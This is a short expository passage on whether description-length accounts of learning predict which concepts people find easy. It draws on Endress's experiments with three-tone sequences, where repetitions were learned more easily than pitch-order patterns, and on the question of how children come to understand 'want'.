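A learner that adopts concepts as soon as they shorten its descriptions might also learn in a different order from people. The psychologist Ansgar Endress objects that formal simplicity doesn't match what people find easy. In one set of experiments, he and his colleagues played people sequences of three tones. They easily learned patterns with a repetition, such as two identical tones in a row, but did poorly with patterns such as "lowest, highest, middle", even though both kinds of pattern have short descriptions.

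Endress and his colleagues concluded that people have specialised ways of perceiving repetitions and don't construct these patterns from general-purpose operations. A defender of description length could reply that the mind's language has a short code for repetition and a long one for the order of pitches. This would fit the results, but only because the defender chose the codes after seeing them. To predict which concepts people will learn first, researchers would have to establish the code lengths from other evidence.

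The same problem applies to "want". If babies are born able to detect goals, they may find wanting easy to understand even if its definition in bare logic is long. The age at which children begin to talk about what people want would then be very weak evidence of how many bits the concept takes.
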